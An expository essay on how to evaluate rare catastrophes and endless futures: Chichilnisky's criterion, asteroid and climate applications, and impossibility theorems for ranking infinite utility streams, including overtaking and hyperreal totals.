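When utility is unbounded, critics worry instead that expected utility gives rare catastrophes too much weight. Buchholz and Schymura (2010), in *Expected Utility Theory and the Tyranny of Catastrophic Risks*, argue that unlikely catastrophes can dominate expected utility calculations unless aversion to risk is implausibly low. Suppose the utility of consumption c is −1/c, which has no lower limit. A one-in-a-million chance that consumption falls to a millionth of its present level is then about as bad as losing half of all consumption for certain. Buchholz and Schymura add that most alternatives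 to expected utility give catastrophes even more weight.

Chichilnisky's remaining claim is that a rare catastrophe deserves more weight than its probability times its badness. She points to brain-imaging studies in which extreme fear activates particular regions, and to choices that expected utility fails to predict. This is evidence about how people behave, but it doesn't show that they should give catastrophes extra weight.

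### A second term for extreme states

Chichilnisky proposes three axioms to replace the classical ones:

- *Linearity and continuity.* An option's value is a linear function of its utilities in the different states, and changing all of them slightly changes the value only slightly.
- *Sensitivity to rare events.* The ranking is not insensitive to rare events.
- *Sensitivity to frequent events.* The ranking does not depend only on what happens in events of arbitrarily small probability.

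Expected utility satisfies the first and third. To satisfy all three, Chichilnisky adds a second term that depends only on what happens as states become more and more extreme.

Suppose the worst solar storm of the next century could have strength 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit, with probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on. Engineers propose three power networks. The sturdy network gives a utility of 0.9 in any storm. The flawed network gives a utility of 1 unless the storm has a strength of exactly 20, which triggers a fault that ends civilisation, with a utility of −1. The limited network gives a utility of 1 up to strength 20, but any stronger storm ends civilisation. The last column shows a weighted average of expected utility (90%) and the utility in the most extreme storms (10%).

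| Network | Chance of disaster | Expected utility | Chichilnisky's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sturdy | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Flawed | about 1 in a million | 0.999998 | 0.999998 |
| Limited | about 1 in a million | 0.999998 | 0.8 |

The criterion puts the limited network last. It would still do so if the network could withstand every storm up to strength 1,000, although disaster would then be almost unimaginably unlikely. In symbols, if x_n is the outcome in state n and p_n is that state's probability, the value of an option is

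W = λ[p_1u(x_1) + p_2u(x_2) + …] + (1 − λ) lim u(x_n),

where λ is between 0 and 1, and "lim" is the number that u(x_n) approaches as n grows. Chichilnisky proved that every ranking that satisfies her axioms has this form, except that the second term can be more general than a limit. Mathematicians call it a purely finitely additive measure. In this example, it gives no weight to any finite set of states.

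The table also shows a weakness in Chichilnisky's criterion. The flawed and limited networks have the same chance of the same disaster, since a storm of strength 20 is as likely as all stronger storms combined. Von Neumann–Morgenstern theory therefore treats them as the same lottery. Chichilnisky's criterion penalises only the limited network, because only that network fails throughout the endless series of stronger storms. Whether a catastrophe gets extra weight thus depends on how we divide up the states, as it did with the deadly pills.

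With finitely many states, no ranking can be sensitive to rare events by Chichilnisky's definition, because we can choose an ε below the smallest probability, and then there is nothing to change. She accepts that without rare events her theory reduces to expected utility.

Some of her applications don't need the new term. One involves an electricity company that wants to maximise expected output while minimising the probability of a blackout. If the company subtracts a penalty proportional to that probability, it is maximising ordinary expected utility with a very low utility for blackouts.

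She also says that her axioms resolve the Allais paradox by giving extra weight to the 1% chance of winning nothing. But her criterion is linear, so payoffs that two options share cancel out, as they do under Independence. It therefore cannot produce the pair of choices most people make either.

### The two dictatorships

*Sustainable development* (2010) applies the same idea to time. Each generation has a utility between 0 and 1, and the endless sequence of these utilities is a utility stream. Chichilnisky calls a ranking of streams a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it puts one stream above another, there is some date after which no changes to the utilities could reverse the order. She calls it a dictatorship of the future if changing the utilities of any finite number of generations never affects the order. Her two axioms rule out both kinds of dictatorship.

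Discounting is a dictatorship of the present. Suppose a person discounts at 3% a year, with the weights scaled to add up to one, and one stream leads another by 0.01. All the years after year 180 have a combined weight of less than 0.005, so changing both streams after that date cannot close the gap. As with rare events, the cutoff depends on the pair being compared. If the lead is 0.0001, changes up to about year 336 could matter. Leah, who discounts lives at 3%, gives every generation some weight, whereas Tess gives none to generations after fifty years.

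Ranking utility streams by their long-run average is a dictatorship of the future. A policy that made the first million years miserable would not lower a stream's rank, because a finite period does not affect an average over infinite time.

Chichilnisky's solution is to add a term of each kind:

W = λ[w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + …] + (1 − λ) lim u_t,

where u_t is the utility in year t and the weights w_t shrink over time. The discounted sum protects the present, and the limit protects the distant future. With finitely many generations, this would be like giving each generation less weight than the one before but adding a bonus for the last.

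She illustrates the difference with a society whose utility will eventually fall to zero for ever if its forests die out. Suppose saving the forests lowers utility by 0.01 a year for 50 years, while losing them lowers it from 0.9 to zero from year 400 onwards. At a 3% discount rate, the discounted loss from saving them is about 0.0077 and the discounted gain is less than 0.00001, so the society lets them die. If the long-run limit of utility has a weight of just 1%, saving them adds 0.009, which exceeds the loss, so the society saves them.

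This objection is stronger than the one about risk. Expected utility gives a rare event little weight because the event probably won't happen, whereas discounting gives little weight to people who will exist and whose lives may be as good as ours. But the four axioms don't require discounting, and they also allow Chichilnisky's criterion for time. A low enough discount rate would also give the far future enough weight to save the forests, without a second term.

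Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020) have since developed such an approach in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*. They weight each generation's utility by the probability that humanity survives long enough for that generation to exist. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, people living in 500 years have a weight of 61%, compared with about 0.00004% at a 3% discount rate. The weighted total is well defined if utility is bounded and the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. This criterion is still a dictatorship of the present by Chichilnisky's definition, so they also propose a mixed criterion that avoids both dictatorships.

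### Asteroids and climate change

Chichilnisky and Eisenberger (2010), in *Asteroids*, consider risk and time together. An asteroid large enough to cause human extinction hits the Earth about once every 100 million years, so an impact is very unlikely in anyone's lifetime but almost certain eventually. They assume that an impact would destroy $120 trillion of output a year for the planet's remaining billion years, and that none will happen in the next 30 years. They compare the present value of this expected loss with two climate scenarios. In one, damage builds up over a century to about 1% of world output. In the other, a sudden change costs $2 trillion a year forever.

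| Discount rate | Asteroid | Gradual warming | Catastrophic warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $500 million | $10 trillion | $65 trillion |
| 5% | $92 million | $3.8 trillion | $38 trillion |
| 10% | $4 million | $900 billion | $18 trillion |

(The text of the paper puts the asteroid loss as high as $92 billion, but the calculation gives $92 million.)

Discounting is responsible for this low value for extinction. Chichilnisky and Eisenberger, who say the value is contrary to common sense, blame expected value instead. If we remove the discounting and let both losses continue for a billion years, the expected loss from the asteroid is more than 50 times that from catastrophic warming, even though the probability of an impact is unchanged.

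Their alternative adds a separate cost for extinction, which they put at $600 trillion and multiply by a weight of one in 100,000 to get $6 billion. They conclude that the world should spend about a tenth as much on preventing asteroid impacts as on preventing global warming, or $170 million a year instead of $3.9 million. However, $6 billion is about one eleven-thousandth of the $66 trillion they use for warming. The same share of the $1.7 billion spent on preventing warming would be about $155,000 a year, less than the world was already spending on asteroids.

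With a weight of one half, the extinction term rises to $300 trillion, which they reject because it would leave no resources for anything else. They instead recommend spending as much as can usefully improve protection, perhaps ten times the existing amount. That advice is sensible, but it is based on what the money would achieve rather than on the new criterion. The extra term doesn't depend on how likely an impact is, and would add the same $6 billion for an asteroid that arrived once every trillion years, so it cannot help a government decide which extinction risk to tackle first.

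### Looking for the best policy

The limit in Chichilnisky's formula exists only if utility settles down in the long run. If civilisation has one good century, then ten bad ones, then a hundred good ones, and so on for ever, neither utility nor its long-run average settles down. The second term can be extended to cover such streams, but Chichilnisky explains that every way of doing so requires the Axiom of Choice, a principle that guarantees a selection exists without giving a rule for making it. So nobody can write down a version of the criterion that ranks all possible futures.

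Even when all the limits exist, there may be no best policy. Asheim and Ekeland (2015), in *Resource Conservation across Generations in a Ramsey-Chichilnisky Model*, study a society that can either consume what it produces or add to a stock, such as capital or a natural resource. Suppose it plans to consume heavily at first and then conserve the stock for the distant future. Delaying the change by another century increases the discounted sum without changing the limit, so it is always an improvement. But delaying for ever loses the long-run benefit, so every plan is worse than some other plan.

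The criterion is also inconsistent over time. When the date for conservation arrives, the people alive then weight their own years as heavily as the planners weighted theirs, so they have the same reason to delay. Asheim and Ekeland therefore treat the generations as players in a game, each choosing its own consumption and taking its successors' behaviour as given. If the society starts with a small and highly productive stock, the result is the same as with discounting alone. If it starts with a large stock that adds little to output, the generations may conserve more than discounting would recommend, because each knows that using up the resource could permanently lower the level at which its successors settle.

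Figuieres and Tidball (2016) praise the criterion for combining efficiency with fairness between generations, but confirm that no plan maximises it for renewable resources when the discount rate is constant. They suggest choosing from a restricted set of plans instead. Chichilnisky replies in *Sustainable development* that a best plan exists if the discount rate falls towards zero, which she thinks fits surveys like that of Cropper and colleagues. In *Avoiding Extinction* (2009), she adds that one also exists if consumption cannot change too quickly, as in real physical systems.

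In the same paper, Chichilnisky answers critics who asked how to choose the weight on the long run. For a resource that could die out, she proves that maximising her criterion is equivalent to maximising discounted utility under the condition that the resource survives. The right weight is the value of a little more of the resource at the point where it only just escapes extinction. This gives the weight a clear meaning, but the weight then depends on the resource and the available technology, so it no longer measures how much people care about the future. A society that already knows the resource must survive could impose that condition directly.

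A more basic difficulty is that the actual future is probably finite. If utility is zero after the last person dies, the limit is zero, and so the second term is the same, whether civilisation lasts for a century or a million years. Chichilnisky accepts that life on Earth will end, but argues that her criterion is still a good guide for a long, finite future. In models of renewable resources, a plan that gives equal weight to every generation stays close to the highest utility level that can last for ever, and it does so for a larger share of the time as the horizon gets longer. Her criterion leads to the same level when a best plan exists, but this is also a reason to simply give the generations equal weight.

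Botzen, van den Bergh and Chichilnisky (2017), in *Climate policy without intertemporal dictatorship*, applied the criterion to DICE, a widely used model of climate and the economy. They replaced the limit with the undiscounted utility of the model's final period, around the year 2200, and varied the weight on the discounted sum.

| Criterion | Emissions cut in 2015 | Emissions cut in 2105 | Warming in 2195 |
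|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discounting | 16% | 44% | 3.5°C |
| Equal weight for all periods | 25% | 67% | 2.4°C |
| Weight of 1 in a billion on the discounted sum | 18% | 46% | 3.3°C |
| Weight of 1 in 10 billion | 5% | 100% | 2.3°C |
| Weight of 1 in 100 billion | 100% | 100% | 0.9°C |

The final period makes little difference to policy until it has almost all the weight. A small further change then shifts policy from modest cuts to an immediate end to emissions. With a weight of one in 10 billion, early generations pollute freely and later ones stop abruptly. Economic output in 2155 is then $266 trillion, compared with $507 trillion when all periods count equally. Botzen and colleagues acknowledge that the first and last generations dominate this result at the expense of those in between, which could be a reason to prefer equal weights.

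## Can an endless future be given a utility at all?

Chichilnisky's criterion assigns a number to an endless future, but its discounted sum still gives early generations more weight than later ones. In 1928 Ramsey called this kind of discounting "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "the weakness of the imagination". Adding up all generations' utilities with equal weight avoids discounting, but it fails to rank some endless futures. One unit per generation and two units per generation both add up to infinity, although the second future is better for everybody.

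### Two modest demands

Economists usually ask a fair ranking of endless utility streams to meet two demands:

- *Pareto.* If one stream is better than another for some generation and worse for none, it is better.
- *Finite anonymity.* Swapping the utilities of two generations leaves a stream exactly as good as before.

Under the Pareto principle, (2, 1, 1, 1, …) is better than (1, 1, 1, 1, …). Finite anonymity implies that (2, 1, 1, 1, …) is exactly as good as (1, 2, 1, 1, …). The same holds for any rearrangement of finitely many generations, because repeated swaps can produce it.

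Full anonymity conflicts with Pareto when infinitely many generations are rearranged. Suppose every second generation fares well, which gives (0, 1, 0, 1, …). If the first generation fares well too, the stream becomes (1, 1, 0, 1, …), which is better by Pareto. But both streams contain infinitely many ones and zeros, so each is a rearrangement of the other, and they are equally good under full anonymity.

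### No number fits

Diamond's *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965) showed that no complete and transitive ranking can meet both demands and also satisfy continuity over streams. Continuity here means that small enough changes to the streams do not reverse a strict preference, where the size of a change is its largest effect on any single generation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's Continuity is a different condition, about probabilities.

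In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no function assigning each stream a real number can meet both demands, even if each generation can only fare well (1) or badly (0). The proof has four steps.

1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, and label generation n with the n-th fraction.
2. For each real number p between 0 and 1, let S_p be the stream in which only the generations with labels below p fare well. Let S_p+ be the same stream with one more generation faring well. By Pareto, S_p+ has a higher number than S_p, so there is a gap between the two numbers.
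3. Take a real number q larger than p. Infinitely many fractions lie between p and q, so infinitely many generations fare well in S_q but not in S_p. If the extra generation in S_p+ is not one of them, finite anonymity lets us swap it with one that is. By Pareto, S_q is then better than S_p+, so the gap for q lies above the gap for p.
4. Every gap contains a fraction, and the gaps do not overlap, so each real number p has a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such function exists.

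Diamond's result follows from this one. Suppose utilities can take any value from 0 to 1. If the ranking of streams were continuous, every stream would be exactly as good as some constant stream, such as (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, …), and the constant value, here 0.4, could serve as the utility of the whole stream.

### Which axiom has to go

A vNM utility function gives every outcome a real number, so anyone who accepts both demands for endless futures must violate at least one of the four axioms. Bounding utility, which dealt with the St Petersburg game, does not help here because Basu and Mitra's proof also applies to bounded functions.

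Giving up Independence is not enough either. Suppose Nora, who weights probabilities, accepts both demands. In the best stream every generation fares well, and in the worst none does. By Continuity, every stream in between is exactly as good as a gamble that gives some probability of the best stream and otherwise the worst. As long as Nora prefers a higher chance of the best stream to a lower one, she ranks the streams in the order of these probabilities. But Basu and Mitra proved that no assignment of real numbers can match her ranking. She therefore has to give up Completeness, Transitivity or Continuity. Since giving up Transitivity exposes her to the simplest money pump, the serious candidates are Completeness and Continuity.

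### A ranking that nobody can write down

In principle, we can keep Completeness, because Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete and transitive ranking meets both demands. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, outlines the proof. It starts with a partial ranking, which puts one stream above another only if we can rearrange finitely many of its generations so that it is better for some generation and worse for none. This leaves many pairs unranked. A theorem from 1930 guarantees that some complete ranking agrees with the partial one, but the theorem relies on the Axiom of Choice, so it gives no rule for ranking the remaining pairs.

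Zame showed that no better proof will supply the rule. To illustrate his argument, suppose a fair coin decides how each generation fares in two separate streams. Any ranking that mathematicians could construct by ordinary means would give a definite probability that the first stream ranks above the second. Swapping generations does not affect the ranking, and a standard theorem says that an event unaffected by such swaps has a probability of either zero or one. The second stream is just as likely to rank above the first, and both probabilities cannot be one, so both are zero. Two random streams are therefore almost certain to rank as equally good.

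Reversing the first generation's fortunes in the second stream leaves that stream just as random as before, so it is still almost certain to be exactly as good as the first stream. But by Pareto, the change has made it either better or worse. This contradiction means that the probability cannot exist. Zame used this result to show that nobody can explicitly describe a ranking and also prove, from the standard axioms of mathematics, that it is complete and transitive and meets both demands.

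Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion from a weaker form of Pareto, which counts a change as an improvement only if infinitely many generations gain. Any complete ranking of this kind would yield a non-Ramsey set, an object that mathematicians cannot construct explicitly. Lauwers concludes that such a ranking can be proved to exist, but nobody will ever be able to write it down.

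These results weaken Gustafsson's defence of Completeness, which was that people need only a way to rank two options when they come to compare them. For endless streams, a person who accepts both demands cannot write down such a method and prove that it always works.

Zame also claimed that if a ranking treats generations equally, almost all pairs of streams are either tied or unranked. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, found a mistake in the proof and gave a counterexample. With a small change to Svensson's construction, two streams tie only if one is a finite rearrangement of the other, and the probability of that is zero for two random streams. A fair ranking can therefore be highly decisive, though it is no easier to describe. Their correction, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?: Correction*, confirms that Zame's other theorems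 stand. It also shows that although the decisive ranking picks a winner in almost every random pair, nothing follows about the probability that the winner is the first stream.

### Favouring the worse-off instead

Someone who wants a usable ranking could try a different idea of fairness. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders*, study a condition called Strong Equity. It applies when two streams differ for only two generations, and the same generation is worse off than the other in both streams. The better stream is the one in which that generation fares better, even if the other loses far more. For example, (3, 4, 6, 6, …) is better than (2, 9, 6, 6, …).

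If utilities are whole numbers from 1 upwards, Dubey and Laguzzi can write down a complete ranking that satisfies both Pareto and Strong Equity. To compare two streams, we find the earliest generation that is at level 1 in one stream but not in the other, and choose the stream in which that generation does better. If there is no such generation, we repeat the search for level 2 or below, then level 3 or below, and so on.

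This ranking never places two different streams level, so it violates finite anonymity. It puts (2, 1, 2, 2, …) above (1, 2, 2, 2, …) because the generation with 1 unit comes later. It also gives absolute priority to the worst-off, so a future in which every generation has 2 units ranks above one in which the first generation has 1 and all the others have 1,000.

The method also needs a lowest utility level to start from. If the possible levels include an endless descending series such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., any complete ranking that satisfies Strong Equity and a weak form of Pareto yields a non-Ramsey set, just as in Lauwers's theorem. With four or more possible levels, no real-valued function can satisfy both Pareto and Strong Equity. A person who accepts both conditions therefore has the same trouble with the vNM axioms as one who accepts anonymity.

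### Discounting and blindness to the future

Discounting explicitly violates finite anonymity. If there is a limit to how well any one generation can fare, the discounted total is finite and satisfies Pareto, and a person who maximises its expected value satisfies all four axioms.

A seemingly technical assumption about continuity can also make preferences neglect the future. Suppose that in each of a series of streams, one generation has utility 1 and all others have 0. The good generation is the 100th in the first stream, the 1,000th in the second, the 10,000th in the third, and so on. By Diamond's measure, each stream differs from a stream of zeros by one full unit, however late the good generation comes. The product topology instead treats two streams as close if they are nearly the same for a long time from the start, so these streams get closer and closer to the stream of zeros. By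 finite anonymity they are all equally good, so continuity in the product topology would require the stream of zeros to be at least as good as they are, which contradicts Pareto.

Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026), in *Future-blindness and the product topology*, show that this kind of continuity makes a person's preferences "eventually blind" to the future. This means that whenever the person prefers one stream to another, improvements to the worse stream that start late enough cannot reverse the preference, even if they grow larger the later they start. Within a broad class of measures, the product topology is the most permissive one under which every continuous preference is eventually blind.

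Tess, who ignores everyone after the next fifty years, is an extreme case because her cut-off is the same for every pair of streams. Leah, who discounts at 3% a year, is less extreme. If an improvement grows by 3% for every year of delay, its discounted value never shrinks, so it can matter however late it starts. Changes that start late enough are sure to leave her choice between two streams unchanged only if there is a limit to how good a year can be. Andrade and colleagues quote Svensson's comment that continuity for endless streams "reflects a value judgement". As Leah's case shows, an economist who assumes continuity for convenience is also deciding how much the distant future can count.

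### Letting one future overtake another

Someone who wants to keep both demands can give up Completeness instead. Under the overtaking criterion, one stream is better than another if its running total stays higher from some date onwards. By this criterion, it is better for the first generation to give up 1,000 units so that every later generation gains a thousandth of a unit, because the total gain exceeds the loss after a million generations.

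The criterion leaves some simple pairs unranked, such as (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …). The first stream's total is higher after every odd generation and equal after every even one, so it never stays higher. Comparing totals only after even generations would make the two streams equally good. Lauwers describes a stronger form of anonymity that has this effect. It allows rearrangements within successive blocks of equal length and is still compatible with Pareto.

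Gaps in the ranking make it harder to say which policy is best. HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* explains that the criterion may pick out a plan that no other plan beats but that does not beat all the others.

Giving up Completeness does not bring back a utility function either, even a weak one that only gives a higher number to whichever option is preferred. Vera's preferences allowed such a function even when she could not rank some of her options. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, proved that no real-valued function can do this for the overtaking criterion. The streams in Basu and Mitra's proof show why. S_p+ overtakes S_p, and S_q overtakes S_p+, so the same uncountable collection of gaps appears.

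Overtaking also depends on the order in which things happen. It ranks (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …) above (1, 0, 1, 0, …), although each stream is a rearrangement of the other. This may be acceptable when the streams describe successive generations, because time gives them a natural order.

### Infinite totals

Toby Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* returns to simply adding up the generations, but allows many different infinite totals. It uses the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small numbers and follow the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Each total is defined by its endless list of running totals. For example, the list 1, 2, 3, … defines the infinite number ω.

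| Stream | Running totals | Hyperreal total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ω |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 2, 4, 6, 8, … | 2ω |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | ω − 1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1, … (ones only at dates 1, 4, 9, 16, …) | 1, 1, 1, 2, … | √ω, rounded down |

These totals satisfy Pareto and finite anonymity. They rise when every generation gains and fall when just one loses, whereas an ordinary sum is infinite in all four cases. A long-run average would distinguish the first stream from the second but not from the third. There are infinitely many levels between the finite numbers and ω, so a short ordered list of utilities like Walt's could not replace the hyperreals.

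Two lists of running totals define the same number if they agree on a "large" set of dates. Any set that leaves out only finitely many dates counts as large. For other sets, such as the odd dates, we have to choose whether the set or its complement is large, and all these choices must be consistent. Mathematicians call such a collection of choices an ultrafilter, and nobody can fully specify one.

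The choice doesn't affect how the four streams in the table rank, but for some futures this arbitrary choice determines whether the total is infinitely good or infinitely bad. Suppose good generations alternate with bad ones and both become ever more extreme, with utilities 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on. The running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. If the odd dates are large, the total is ω/2 + 1/2. If the even dates are large, it is −ω/2. Grouping the generations leads to the same puzzle. If we pair them from the start, every pair adds −1, but if we set the first generation aside and pair the rest, every pair adds 1.

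Ord treats the sign of this total as indeterminate, so one stream is better than another only if its total is higher under every ultrafilter. This gives the same incomplete ranking as the overtaking criterion. Fixing one ultrafilter would give a complete ranking, but nobody could describe it. Hyperreal numbers therefore leave a person with the same two options that Zame and Lauwers found.

They add a measure of how much better one stream is than another, which helps in comparing gambles. A 60% chance of 2 units per generation for ever, and a 40% chance of nothing, is worth 1.2ω, so it is better than a certain 1 unit per generation for ever, which is worth ω.

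The totals also have a strange implication for growth. If a civilisation with utilities 1, 2, 3, … starts one generation late, the stream becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, … and the total falls by ω. Some form of this result follows from Pareto, because the delay produces the same stream as making every generation one unit worse off. Anyone who accepted these totals would impose any finite loss on the people alive today to avoid the delay. If utility instead stayed at 1 per generation, the same delay would lower the total by only 1.

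### Infinitely small probabilities

Hyperreal utilities violate Continuity. Suppose every generation will have 1 unit, and we can either give one generation an extra unit for certain or take a gamble that might give every generation an extra unit. The certain gain raises the total to ω + 1. A gamble that succeeds with probability p has an expected total of ω + pω, which is more than ω + 1 for every ordinary p above zero, so no ordinary probability makes the two options equally good.

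A reader discussing *Evaluating the Infinite* on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why anyone who rejects Continuity should still maximise expected utility, since the axioms were the reason to do so. Hausner's theorem is part of the answer, because it derives the averaging of utilities without assuming Continuity. Another answer is to keep Continuity but allow infinitely small probabilities. If p is 1/ω, the gamble is worth exactly ω + 1.

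In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio use the surreal numbers to prove a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem along these lines. John Conway discovered these numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small numbers as well as the ordinary real numbers. *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager* has a similar theorem for hyperreal numbers.

Surreal utilities restore some obvious preferences. Consider three gambles on a fair coin, each of which gives an infinite reward on heads. On tails, the first gives nothing, the second a gain of 10,000 and the third a loss of 10,000. With a single infinity, all three are equally good. If the infinite reward is instead worth the surreal number ω, the gambles are worth 0.5ω, 0.5ω + 5,000 and 0.5ω − 5,000, so the second is best and the third is worst.

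It is less clear what it means to believe something to degree 1/ω. Chen and Rubio describe Rene, who can have a free ticket in a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. She would rather have the ticket than not, but would not pay any sum for it, however small. An infinitely small chance of winning explains both attitudes. Such beliefs are therefore coherent, but no amount of evidence about an actual risk could show that its probability was 1/ω rather than tiny but not infinitely small.

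Their theorem also does not determine how good an endless future is. It covers only finitely many possibilities whose utilities are already given, and they leave infinite sums to later work. Ord's method gives totals for streams, but it cannot directly add infinitely many infinite totals, as evaluating a lottery over infinitely many endless futures would require. The method also needs a starting point, such as today when counting generations, and there is no natural one if value is spread through infinite space.

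### If the future is only very long

The impossibility theorems depend on streams that never end. Suppose that every possible future ends eventually and that utility is zero from then on. Every stream then has a finite total, even if there is no limit on how late the end can come. Ranking streams by this total satisfies Pareto and treats all generations equally. For lotteries with finitely many outcomes, someone who maximises the expected total satisfies all four axioms.

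The puzzle about the alternating future also becomes easier. Its total is positive if the last generation is odd-numbered and negative if it is even-numbered. Which generation is last is a fact about the world, so a person can assign it a probability instead of choosing an ultrafilter. Overtaking also has a natural meaning here, since a plan that overtakes another has the higher total for every sufficiently late end date. HET Website describes a related idea by Peter Hammond and James Mirrlees, which compares endless plans by what they achieve before a date after which nothing matters.

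Ord points out that uncertainty about the risk of extinction can still make the expected length of the future infinite, even if extinction is certain to happen eventually. Suppose the yearly risk is constant, but all we know is that it lies between zero and 1%, with every value equally likely. Risks between 0.5% and 1% contribute about 69 years to the expected length, risks between 0.25% and 0.5% contribute another 69, and so on without end. The total is infinite, like the expected prize in the St Petersburg game.

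If we knew that the risk would never fall below some minimum, this problem would not arise, and equal treatment would lead to the extinction discounting described earlier. Hammond and Stern (2018) base equal treatment on an imagined choice by someone who does not know which person they will be, and extend the idea to populations of uncertain size.

Few people can be completely sure that the future will end. Basu and Mitra's theorem still applies to anyone who gives an endless future even a one-in-a-trillion chance and wants to rank all the forms it might take.

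Even a future that is certain to end can come close to violating Continuity. If there will be ten million generations and a person counts them all equally, an extra unit for one generation is exactly as good as a one-in-ten-million chance of an extra unit for every generation. This break-even probability is above zero, as Continuity requires, but it gets closer to zero as the future gets longer.
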